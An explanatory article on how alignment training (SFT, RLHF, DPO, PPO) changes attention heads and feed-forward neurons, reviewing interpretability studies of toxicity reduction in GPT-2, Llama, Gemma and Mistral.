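# How alignment training changes attention heads and feed-forward layers so that they respond to harmful content

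## How alignment training penalises outputs and reaches the inside of a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text to produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a racist rant or a request for bomb-making instructions, a base model will often continue the rant or supply the instructions, because its training data contains both kinds of text. Developers then use alignment training to make the model more likely to produce outputs they want and less likely to produce outputs they forbid. This training is the main reason a commercial chatbot usually refuses to explain how to build a bomb.

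Alignment training normally scores only the model's output text, although a few newer methods also apply losses to internal activations. Training changes the output by changing the model's weights, which determine every intermediate step between prompt and answer. A penalty on text therefore alters how particular components react to a harmful prompt. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, investigate which components change, and by how much, mostly by comparing a model before and after training.

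### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write a transformer's computation as a series of additions. For each token the model maintains a vector called the residual stream. In GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, this vector has 1,024 numbers. Each layer updates it twice:

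h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for the layer's attention heads and MLP for its feed-forward layer. Since components only add to the vector, the final vector equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and feed-forward layers. (The equations leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector.) The model then multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

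An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It multiplies each token's residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. How well the current token's query matches an earlier token's key determines an attention weight, and the head adds a weighted mix of the earlier values to the current token. In the prompt "How do I build a bomb?", the last token is the question mark, which carries no information about bombs on its own. The model begins its answer at that token, so some head has to copy the information there before the model can refuse.

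A feed-forward layer handles each token separately. Its output is a weighted sum:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + b, where mᵢ = f(x·kᵢ)

Here x is the vector the layer receives, b is a constant, and each neuron i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention heads. The dot product x·kᵢ is large when x points in a similar direction to kᵢ. The activation function f turns this dot product into the neuron's activation mᵢ. A common choice of f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The key vector therefore determines when a neuron activates, and the value vector determines what it then adds to the residual stream.

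Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested this reading on a 16-layer model. They drew 160 keys at random, retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers these were mostly surface patterns, such as a shared last word, while keys in the upper layers more often matched a topic, such as television shows.

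A neuron does not generally stand for one idea. In the same model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the whole layer promoted most differed from the top token of every neuron in it. Barez and colleagues point out that many neurons also react to several unrelated concepts, which is why much recent work uses learned dictionaries of features instead. Even so, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that neurons are almost as easy to interpret as features from the most popular kind of dictionary. The formula is slightly more complicated in newer models such as Llama 3, because their feed-forward layers multiply each neuron's activation by a second, separately learned term.

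### The training objectives

The model being trained gives a response y probability π(y), and a frozen copy of the starting model gives it probability π₀(y). For a harmful prompt, the preferred response y⁺ is typically a refusal and the rejected response y⁻ a harmful answer.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest objective. It minimises −log π(y⁺), the ordinary prediction loss, on example responses, some of which are refusals. The loss has no term for rejected responses.

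Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a model that has already gone through SFT. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model r on their choices. The usual assumption is that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then trains to maximise the average of

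r(y) − β log [π(y)/π₀(y)]

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models, and β sets its weight. The model samples a response, the reward model scores it, and the update makes that response more likely if the score is higher than expected and less likely if it is lower.

A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, and these can conflict. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, use the prompt "How to become a serial killer" as an illustration. A detailed answer is the more helpful response and a refusal is the safer one, so a labeller who must pick a single winner has an awkward choice. Their solution was to collect separate rankings, and to train a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. Training then maximises reward on the condition that average cost stays below a limit d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the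 resulting objective compactly as

R(y) − λ (C(y) − d)

The multiplier λ sets how heavily the objective penalises harm. It rises while the model's responses exceed the limit on harm and falls once they comply, so developers don't have to decide in advance how to weigh helpfulness against harm. The objective can also include the KL penalty, as it does in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

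Unlearning acts directly on the likelihoods of responses. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studies a form that minimises the prediction loss on the preferred response minus γ times the prediction loss on the rejected one. The second term has no lower bound, so training can keep lowering the total indefinitely by making the rejected response less likely.

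Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses pairs, but with a brake. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result about RLHF. The model that maximises the RLHF objective has the form π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the same for every response to a given prompt. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [π(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z

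Human preferences, on the assumption above, depend only on the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model:

loss = −log σ(β × margin), where margin = log [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]

Each log-ratio measures how far training has moved a response's probability from its starting value. A gradient step raises log π(y⁺) and lowers log π(y⁻), and it scales both changes by β times a weight, σ(−β × margin).

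Suppose β = 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693 and the weight is 0.5. If training continues until the log-ratio is +5 for the preferred response and −15 for the rejected one, the margin is 20 and β times the margin is 2. The loss has then fallen to −log σ(2) = 0.127 and the weight to σ(−2) = 0.12, so this pair affects the model's parameters about a quarter as strongly as it did at first. A log-ratio of −15 makes the rejected response more than three million times less likely, but spread evenly over 100 tokens, it cuts each token's probability by only about 14%.

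The loss depends only on the margin. Log-ratios of −5 and −25 also give a margin of 20, and so the same loss of 0.127, even though the preferred response has become about 150 times less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to responses with a similar meaning, but the paper documents cases in which it went to responses with the opposite meaning. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses both dropped sharply on test data too. A model that stops giving the harmful answer after DPO may therefore not have learned to give the refusal in the dataset.

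### Three different penalties

The word "penalty" can refer to three parts of these objectives. In RLHF, it can mean a low reward or a high harm score for a response the model has just sampled. DPO and unlearning don't sample or score responses, so there it means lowering the likelihood of a rejected response already in the dataset. The KL penalty is a term that grows as the model being trained moves away from the starting model.

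Low rewards and lowered likelihoods push the model away from harmful text. The KL penalty does not depend on whether the text is harmful, so on a harmful prompt it pulls the model back towards the answer the starting model would have given. Its purpose is to protect fluency and general ability, and to keep the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. DPO has no separate KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model in the log-ratios.

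The KL penalty may still affect what researchers find inside a model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, suggest that it discourages large shifts in any one weight and so spreads the effect of training thinly over many layers. This hypothesis is uncertain because the penalty applies to output probabilities, not to weights. A weight could change a lot without increasing the penalty if the outputs on the training prompts stayed the same.

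### From the output to a single neuron

Training uses backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This calculation is short for a single neuron in a feed-forward layer.

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the layer's output: it points in the direction in which a change to that output would raise the loss fastest. The neuron adds its activation times v to the output, so a small increase in the activation changes the loss at the rate g·v. The activation is f(x·k), so it changes with the dot product x·k at the rate f′, the slope of the activation function at that point. And the dot product changes with the key vector k at the rate x. Multiplying the three rates and stepping downhill with learning rate η gives

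Δk = −η (g·v) f′(x·k) x

The key vector therefore moves along the line of the layer's input. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) show in *Backward Lens* that this holds for weight matrices generally, because the gradient of a matrix is always a product of its inputs and the errors passed back to it. They call the change to the keys an "imprint", because training adds copies of the input to the keys or subtracts them. The value vectors change by Δv = −η m g, which shifts what the neuron adds to the layer's output in the direction that lowers the loss.

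The sign of g·v determines whether a neuron gains or loses a copy of x. In the last layer, g is easy to read (again ignoring normalisation). When training raises the likelihood of a target token with probability p, the gradient on that token's logit is p − 1, which is negative, and the gradient on every other token's logit is that token's probability, which is positive. Backpropagating these gradients through the unembedding matrix gives a g that points away from the target token's embedding and towards the embeddings of competing tokens. When training lowers a token's likelihood, all the signs flip.

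If a neuron's value vector promotes a penalised token, g·v is positive, so its key moves away from x and the neuron will activate less on similar inputs. If the neuron promotes the opening words of a refusal, g·v is negative, so its key moves towards x and the neuron will activate more. The calculation also explains how SFT can suppress harmful answers even when the training data contains none. Training the model to say "I cannot" lowers the logit of every competing token in proportion to that token's current probability, so if the model was about to begin with "Sure", the logit for "Sure" falls the most.

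In a toy example, a harmful prompt produces x = (1, 2). The first number of the layer's output promotes the harmful answer, and the second promotes refusal. One neuron has k = (0.5, 0.5) and v = (1, 0), so it promotes the harmful answer, and its activation is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5. A second neuron has k = (0.2, 0.1) and v = (0, 1), so it promotes refusal, and its activation is 0.4. The training loss gives g = (0.5, −0.5). With a learning rate of 0.1 and ReLU, whose slope is 1 for any active neuron, the harm-promoting neuron's key changes by −0.1 × 0.5 × (1, 2) = (−0.05, −0.1). The refusal-promoting neuron's key changes by the same amount with the opposite sign. The table shows the activations before and after this update for the harmful prompt and for two prompts not used in it.

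| Neuron | Harmful prompt, x = (1, 2) | Unrelated prompt, x = (2, −1) | Partly similar prompt, x = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes the harmful answer | 1.50 → 1.25 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.45 |
| Promotes refusal | 0.40 → 0.65 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.20 → 0.25 |

The unrelated prompt is at right angles to the harmful one, so nothing changes for it. The partly similar prompt gets a fifth of the effect. This example shows one plausible reason why safety-trained models sometimes refuse innocent questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

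Real training is more complicated than this. Katz and colleagues left normalisation layers out of their theory, and their experiments used single edits with plain gradient descent, whereas developers train on many thousands of examples with optimisers that rescale each step. Harmless examples in the same training run also counteract some of the changes. When a ReLU neuron is inactive on an input, its slope is zero, so it learns nothing from that input. Smoother activation functions such as GELU, which GPT-2 uses, let a little of the update through.

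Training also changes the earlier layers that produce the vector x. This matters when interpreting experiments, because a neuron can become less active on harmful prompts even though its own key has hardly changed, if its input now points in a slightly different direction. The same rule about inputs and errors applies to the query, key and value matrices of attention heads, so training can also change which earlier tokens a head attends to and what it copies from them. The derivation gives the direction in which training pushes each component, but not which components end up producing the change in behaviour.

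### Measuring what a component does

Researchers study a model's internals by observing its activations or interfering with them. The simplest observational tool is the linear probe, a classifier that takes a layer's activations as input and learns to predict a label such as "harmful" or "harmless". If it does well on new examples, the activations contain information that correlates with the label. That information may not be harmfulness itself, since the harmful prompts in a dataset may also be shorter or contain more violent words. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and check how much its accuracy drops. Even a probe that passes this test doesn't show that later layers use the information. Barez and colleagues warn that a representation can hold leftover information that no later computation uses.

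An even simpler method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation over harmless prompts from the average over harmful prompts. The dot product of a new activation with the resulting direction gives a score. The choice of prompts determines what the direction represents. If the model refuses all the harmful prompts and answers all the harmless ones, the direction mixes harmfulness with refusal, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't distinguish the two. Separating them requires harmful prompts that the model answers, or harmless ones that it refuses.

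Projection onto the vocabulary, which many papers call the logit lens, multiplies an activation or a value vector by the unembedding matrix and lists the highest-scoring tokens. For a value vector, these are the tokens that the neuron would promote if its output went straight to the end of the model. The list is often informative in upper layers but can mislead in lower ones, because later layers may transform the neuron's output. Geva and colleagues compared each value vector's top token with the token that followed the text that most activated its key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11, the match rate climbed to 3.5%, which is low but thousands of times higher than chance.

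Ablation is the most direct way to interfere with a model's computation. Researchers set a component's activation to zero or to its average, or remove one direction from the residual stream, and observe how the behaviour changes. If the model stops refusing, but still refuses when a random component of the same size is ablated instead, the original component was necessary for refusal on those prompts. It helps to test unrelated abilities too, because the model may have stopped refusing only because the ablation broke it. Continued refusals are much weaker evidence that the component isn't involved, because other components may carry the same information or compensate for its loss.

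Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its activation from another run. For example, researchers can record a head's output on a harmful prompt and insert it while the model processes a harmless one. If the model then refuses, that output was sufficient to trigger refusal in that context. They can also move an activation from the aligned model into the base model to test whether the change in that one component produces the new behaviour. The result depends on which second run they choose, and a patched model may enter a state that never arises in normal use. A small set of components also rarely accounts for all of the variation in a behaviour; Barez and colleagues put the usual figure at 60–80%.

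Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs. If adding a direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, then that direction can influence refusal. This doesn't show that ordinary refusals depend on it, since a large enough addition may act through pathways that the model does not normally use. Ablating the same direction helps test whether they do. Crosscoders, which are feature dictionaries trained on two models at once, can also be used to compare the models, but their findings need to be checked with the same kinds of intervention.

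### Why reacting to harm is different from causing refusal

A neuron or head can activate strongly on harmful prompts without producing the refusal. In the toy example, the harm-promoting neuron has an activation of 1.5 on the harmful prompt and 0.5 on the unrelated one before training, so a probe would pick it out as a harm detector. But its output promotes the forbidden answer, and ablating it would make a refusal more likely. Representing harm is useful even before alignment training, since a base model could hardly predict the next word of a crime novel or a hate-filled forum post without some representation of what kind of text it was processing.

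Measurements on large models show a similar pattern. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extracted a harm direction from GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by comparing closely matched harmful and harmless requests. The direction separated the two groups extremely well, with their averages about five standard deviations apart. Yet its cosine with the refusal direction was only 0.16, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Two random directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so harm and refusal seem to be weakly related in the model.

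*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar split between harm and refusal signals in a multilingual model, and the two signals were also strongest at different depths. The separation between harmful and harmless prompts was modest and peaked at layer 9. The change in the residual stream that accompanied refusal was close to perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10, and its size kept growing with depth, from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. In a more direct steering test, the experimenters added the harm direction at layer 10, and its effect on the probability of a refusal token died out before reaching the output.

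## Training GPT-2 and three larger models away from toxic text

Toxic text, meaning insults, slurs and obscenities, was an early test case for tracing the effects of alignment training to individual neurons. In 2024, Lee and colleagues compared GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO. The model has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 in total. The training taught this base model to continue rude sentences more politely, but not to refuse anything. Its most likely next word after "Holy" changed from a swear word to "cow".

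Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO leaves the neurons that promote toxic text intact and changes the model's computation to bypass them. A later paper, co-written by Lee, found that reducing those neurons' activation accounts for only a small part of DPO's effect.

### Finding neurons that promote toxic words

Lee and colleagues began the search by training a linear probe to distinguish toxic from non-toxic online comments. They ran 561,808 labeled comments through the model and averaged the last layer's residual stream over the tokens of each comment. They trained the probe on 90% of these averages, and it classified 94% of the rest correctly. The probe's weights form a vector w in the same space as the neurons' value vectors. Lee and colleagues calculated the cosine between w and every value vector in the model, and kept the 128 vectors with the highest cosines.

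Projecting these vectors onto the vocabulary gave recognisable lists of words. Neuron 770 in layer 19 promotes swear words, "garbage" and "trash". A neuron in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

A value vector can resemble the probe without much affecting what the model writes, so Lee and colleagues also ran a steering test. They gave the model 1,199 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, chosen because they tend to produce extremely toxic continuations, and subtracted a multiple of one vector from the last layer as the model wrote. Average toxicity, as scored automatically by Perspective API, fell from 0.453 to 0.245 when they subtracted the probe's direction and to 0.305 with the value vector of neuron 770. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7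 to around 23.5.

These directions can influence toxic output, but a steering test doesn't measure how much neuron 770 normally contributes. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) comes closer to measuring the normal contribution of toxic neurons, in a multilingual model called mGPT. Of 100 candidate neurons, 36 were active on prompts that drew toxic continuations, and some of these promoted words with similar meanings in several languages. Lowering the activations of all 36 reduced average toxicity across 17 languages, so toxic neurons do help produce toxic text. The experiment doesn't show whether DPO works by lowering their activations.

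### How small changes add up to an offset

To build the DPO pairs, Lee and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with sentences from Wikipedia and used its most likely continuation as the preferred response. They generated the rejected response with PPLM, a technique that pushes a model's activations towards a chosen attribute while it writes, and used the toxicity probe to guide it. This produced 24,576 pairs, though training converged after about 6,700. The method was somewhat circular because the probe that located the toxic neurons also shaped the text that DPO penalised, so the experiment was likely to find changes along the probe's direction. Toxic text written by people might have changed other components more.

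Training cut average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity rose to 23.34, and the F1 score, which measures word overlap between the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones, stayed about the same (0.193 before, 0.195 after). But the weights barely changed, and every parameter, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value.

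The most toxic neurons activated less after DPO even though their keys had hardly changed, so their inputs must have changed. Lee and colleagues describe this geometrically, using each neuron's activation region, the set of inputs x for which its activation f(x·k) is above zero. They define the offset δ as the residual stream after DPO minus the residual stream before DPO, measured just before a feed-forward layer. If x·k was 3 before DPO and δ·k is −2.5, the neuron now receives 0.5 and barely activates, even though the neuron itself is the same. At layer 19, δ pointed in a similar direction for many different prompts, and it moved the residual stream towards regions where neuron 770 activated less or not at all.

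They then looked for the source of the offset in the value vectors of earlier layers. To their surprise, most of these had shifted in roughly the opposite direction to δ. These shifts can still contribute towards δ because GPT-2's activation function, GELU, gives inactive neurons a small negative activation instead of zero, and multiplying a shift by a negative number reverses its direction.

The update rule for value vectors, Δv = −η m g, predicts this. The change in what the neuron writes is m times Δv, or −η m² g. Since m² can't be negative, the neuron's output always moves in the direction that lowers the loss, while the value vector moves the opposite way whenever m is negative. Each neuron's change is tiny, but 77,824 neurons come before layer 19. If each added 0.0001 in the same direction, the total would be 7.8.

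There is also a theoretical reason to expect something like an offset. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that, for a single next token, the difference in log-probability between a preferred and a rejected token equals h·(e⁺ − e⁻), where h is the final residual stream and e⁺ and e⁻ are the two tokens' output embeddings. The gradient with respect to h is therefore parallel to e⁺ − e⁻ whatever the prompt. If many training pairs contrast similar words, their gradients point in similar directions, and DPO acts roughly like adding one fixed vector. This is a local approximation for a fixed pair of tokens, and real responses contain many different tokens. In the first version of their paper, Lee and colleagues suggested testing the idea directly by training only the model's bias terms, which add the same vector to every input, and seeing whether toxicity falls as much. They left this test for future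 work.

The published version added a larger model, Llama-2-7B. DPO reduced its toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138, and the toxic neurons again became less active. Llama neurons multiply f(x·k), which acts as a gate, by a second learned term, and both fell for the top toxic neurons. However, Lee and colleagues did not find the pattern of opposing shifts in earlier layers that they had seen in GPT-2, so the origin of the change in Llama-2 remains unexplained.

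### Why the weights moved so little

Lee and colleagues didn't test their hypothesis about the KL penalty by training a comparison model without one, and their training settings alone may explain why the weights changed so little. They trained on about 6,700 pairs in batches of four, which makes roughly 1,700 updates, with a learning rate of one millionth. Their optimiser, RMSprop, rescales gradients so that a typical step is about as large as the learning rate. Even a weight that moved in the same direction at every update would change by only about 0.002. Most cosines would probably stay close to 1 with these settings, whatever the objective.

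Sasaki and Sato (2026) also question whether DPO acts on all weights evenly. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, they calculated the gradient of the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities for individual preference pairs. Over 90% of the gradient's entries were close to zero in models ranging from GPT-2 Small to one with 9 billion parameters. Their explanation is that preferred and rejected responses often share many words, especially near the beginning, and the contributions of shared words cancel when one response's gradient is subtracted from the other's.

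A sparse change to the weights can still shift activations everywhere, because all later neurons read from the same residual stream. Such a change is harder to reconcile with the idea that every weight contributes a little. But Sasaki and Sato used general preference data, whose paired responses may overlap more than a neutral continuation and a toxic one do, so the toxicity experiments may have involved less cancellation.

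### How much the toxic neurons explain

If Lee's account is right and DPO works by quietening toxic neurons, then quietening them by the same amount in the original model should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) tested this by activation patching in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, using GPT-2 Medium and three larger base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model with DPO on 24,576 pairs built in the same way, and trained a new toxicity probe for each.

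For each model, the researchers picked the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to the probe. In the original model, they changed only those neurons' activations, setting them to the averages measured after DPO. In GPT-2, DPO had lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.210. Changing these neurons lowered it to 0.465, which is 24% of DPO's effect. The share was smaller in the other models.

| Model | Toxicity of original model | After DPO | Original with 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
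|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

Under a stricter definition, a neuron counted as toxic only if the ten words its value vector promotes most included at least one toxic word. This left 59 neurons in GPT-2 and 3 in Gemma. Patching those reproduced between 0.4% and 20% of the effect. The share also depends on how it is measured. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier version of the same work, added up changes along the probe's direction and got 31.8%.

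The GPT-2 scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the two papers use different toxicity scorers. Yang and colleagues used Detoxify, a classifier built on the language model BERT. It gave the original GPT-2 an average of 0.545 on the same 1,199 prompts where Perspective API had given 0.453. Most of this gap probably comes from the scorer, since the two papers report the same F1 scores both before and after DPO, and the same perplexities once converted to the same scale.

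Lee and colleagues were right that the toxic neurons matter. In GPT-2, 256 neurons are 0.26% of the total, so producing 24% of the effect makes them about 90 times as influential as an average neuron. But Lee and colleagues wrongly inferred from the drop in these neurons' activation that it was the main reason toxicity fell. An offset in the residual stream changes the input to every later neuron and attention head, and part of it can reach the output without passing through any of them. The patching result is compatible with an offset, but not with one that works mainly by avoiding toxic neurons.

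### Four groups of neurons

The toxic neurons explain little of the effect, so Yang and colleagues looked at all the feed-forward neurons together. A neuron with activation m and value vector v contributes m(v·w) along the toxicity direction, where w is the probe scaled to length 1. A neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity therefore adds to it when its activation is negative. Negative activations are common because the activation functions in all four models allow small negative values. About half of the neurons in the three larger models, and 87% of those in GPT-2, have negative average activations.

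Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose toxic contribution fell during DPO into four groups by the sign of v·w and the sign of the activation before training.

| Group | Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change that reduces toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | towards toxicity | positive | activation falls |
| TN | towards toxicity | negative | activation becomes more negative |
| AP | away from toxicity | positive | activation rises |
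| AN | away from toxicity | negative | activation rises towards zero |

Two invented neurons show how this works. The first has v·w = 0.5 and an activation of 0.8, so it writes 0.40 along the toxicity direction and belongs to TP. DPO lowers its activation to 0.7 and its contribution to 0.35. The second has v·w = −0.5 and an activation of −0.10, so it belongs to AN. Its contribution is also positive, −0.10 × −0.5 = 0.05. DPO raises its activation to −0.04, which lowers its contribution to 0.02. Together the two neurons now write 0.37 instead of 0.45. The second neuron provides three eighths of this reduction, even though it would never appear on a list of toxic neurons and is inactive by the usual standard.

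Of the 57,501 GPT-2 neurons whose toxic contribution fell, about half belong to AN, like the second neuron, and only 7% belong to TP, the group that contains the neurons Lee and colleagues had focused on. In the larger models, the four groups are closer in size, each with 20% to 30% of the neurons.

Yang and colleagues tested the groups by patching them into the original model one after another. In GPT-2, patching TP alone lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.407, and adding AN lowered it to 0.216, almost as low as with DPO. In Llama, patching TP and AN together lowered it only to 0.465, and most of the reduction came from the other two groups. The next table compares patching all four groups with DPO. Figures in brackets are F1 scores (higher is better).

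| Model | Original | DPO | All four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 (0.193) | 0.210 (0.195) | 0.139 (0.170) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 (0.225) | 0.241 (0.221) | 0.278 (0.207) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 (0.231) | 0.245 (0.228) | 0.260 (0.213) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 (0.221) | 0.191 (0.223) | 0.138 (0.209) |

Patching beats DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral but does slightly worse in Llama and Gemma. (The paper's appendix lists DPO's score for Mistral as 0.221 instead of 0.191, which doesn't change the ranking.) Patching results in a lower F1 than DPO in all four models.

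Part of DPO's changes can reduce toxicity more than DPO itself because of how the four groups were chosen. They contain only neurons whose toxic contribution fell, which make up between 52% and 58% of all feed-forward neurons. The contributions of the others rose. When Yang and colleagues patched only those others, toxicity went up in every model, reaching 0.853 in GPT-2. DPO's effect along the toxicity direction is thus the difference between a large decrease and a large increase, and patching the four groups transfers only the decrease.

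This weakens the result as an explanation of DPO. If training had shifted every activation at random, about half of the neurons would write less toxicity than before, and patching only those would make the model less toxic, even though the training had no such tendency. The actual shifts look similar to random ones. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues report correlations of 0.001 to 0.004 between a neuron's shift and its similarity to the probe, and describe the shifts as largely random. They can't be entirely random, since DPO did reduce toxicity and more than half of the neurons moved the right way in all four models. But the success of the four groups mainly shows that many small changes along the toxicity direction can add up to a large one. A fairer test of the feed-forward layers would patch the neurons that write more toxicity together with those that write less, and a run with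 random shifts would show how much of the result comes from selection.

The groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues tried three directions instead, which corresponded roughly to offensive swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one of them and away from it on at least one other. The same neuron could therefore be toxic or anti-toxic depending on the kind of toxicity, so the four groups were no longer well defined. Methods that find neurons by comparing two models' activations on harmful requests do not depend on a probe in this way.

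### An edit that imitates DPO

Yang and colleagues also tried to get DPO's result without any training, using only the original model and the probe. Their edit groups all neurons, including those whose toxic contribution DPO would not have reduced, by the sign of their activation and the sign of their alignment with the probe. It selects a fraction of each group, starting with the neurons most closely aligned with the probe, and changes each selected activation by 1% in the direction that reduces toxicity. For instance, a toxic-aligned neuron's activation falls from 0.80 to 0.792, and an anti-toxic neuron's activation rises from −0.100 to −0.099.

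With 55% of neurons selected, the edit reduced toxicity to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, all lower than after DPO. In Llama it tied with DPO at 0.241. Perplexity was lower after the edit than after DPO in every model. However, the edit reduced F1 by 5% in GPT-2, about 9% in Gemma and Mistral, and 13% in Llama, while DPO changed it by less than 2% in each model. Selecting 80% of neurons cut Llama's toxicity to 0.045 but lowered its F1 further, from 0.196 to 0.186.

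A second version of the edit replaced the probe with a direction calculated from ten word embeddings, five for swear words and insults and five for friendly words such as "hello" and "peace". This also worked, but less well, and at the 55% setting it fell short of DPO in all four models.

The edit uses no information from the trained model, so it avoids the selection problem and is better evidence that small, widespread shifts can reduce toxicity. But when Yang and colleagues made the change five times as large and applied it to 50% of neurons, toxicity fell by less in all four models than it had with the 1% change to 55% of neurons. In Mistral, the score was 0.264 instead of 0.125. If the edit simply pushed the model along the toxicity direction, a push almost five times as strong should have had more effect. Something else about the edit must matter too, and DPO may reduce toxicity in a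 different way even where the scores match.

### Reinforcement learning against negative sentiment

The evidence so far comes from a single training method. *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* (Anand and Getzen, 2024), a course project at Brown University, repeated much of Lee's analysis with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF. PPO limits how far each update can change the model's probabilities. The project used it to reduce negative sentiment in a version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews. A harsh review isn't harmful, so the study is much weaker evidence about harm than about the training method. With a sentiment classifier as the reward model, the average sentiment score on new prompts rose from 0.27 to 0.80.

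As with DPO, the weights hardly changed. Nearly all had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their original values, and the value vectors that promoted words such as "useless" and "mediocre" still promoted the same words. Anand and Getzen expected activations to fall for the ten value vectors most similar to a probe for negative sentiment. Some did, but others rose slightly. Projections onto the vocabulary nevertheless showed that the model promoted negative concepts less overall.

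Lee attributes the improvement to neurons becoming less active, which would not predict this result. The result fits better with the finding that close to half of all neurons shift toward toxicity during DPO and the rest outweigh them. But ten neurons from one small model are weak evidence, and Anand and Getzen suggest that the result may be due to chance in which neurons were chosen.

### Whether training removes the capability or bypasses it

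The three papers agree that training leaves the unwanted capability in the model. Lee and colleagues call it bypassed, Yang and colleagues call it "thinly masked", and Anand and Getzen compare the effect of PPO to a wrapper around the original model.

The trained model's outputs are the most direct evidence that it can still produce toxic text. After DPO, GPT-2's toxicity score on the toxic prompts averaged 0.208, well above zero. The swear word that had been its most likely next word after "Holy" became less likely, but still ranked fourth.

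A cosine similarity above 0.99 between a component's weights before and after training doesn't show that the component still works as it did, because changes that small were enough to cut toxicity by more than half. A vector can gain a perpendicular component 14% as long as the original and still have a cosine above 0.99. The value vectors still promote the same words, which is more informative because it shows what those neurons would contribute if they became active.

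Researchers could also bring the toxic behaviour back by intervening inside the trained models, completely in GPT-2 after DPO and partly in Llama-2 and in GPT-2 after PPO. At least some of what produced the behaviour had therefore survived training. The partial returns could mean either that training had removed something or that the intervention was too crude. These tests would be more convincing with the same intervention on the original model as a control. If toxicity rose by a similar amount there, the intervention would be adding a new push towards toxic words instead of undoing the effect of training.

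Lee and colleagues originally used "bypassed" to mean a detour around the regions that activate toxic neurons. That detour accounts for only a minor part of the change from training, and the description fits GPT-2 best. Lee and colleagues could not trace the detour to earlier layers in Llama-2, and in the four models that Yang and colleagues tested, at least three quarters of DPO's effect lay outside the toxic neurons. There is better support for the looser claim that training changes how strongly the model uses its components much more than it changes what those components can write.

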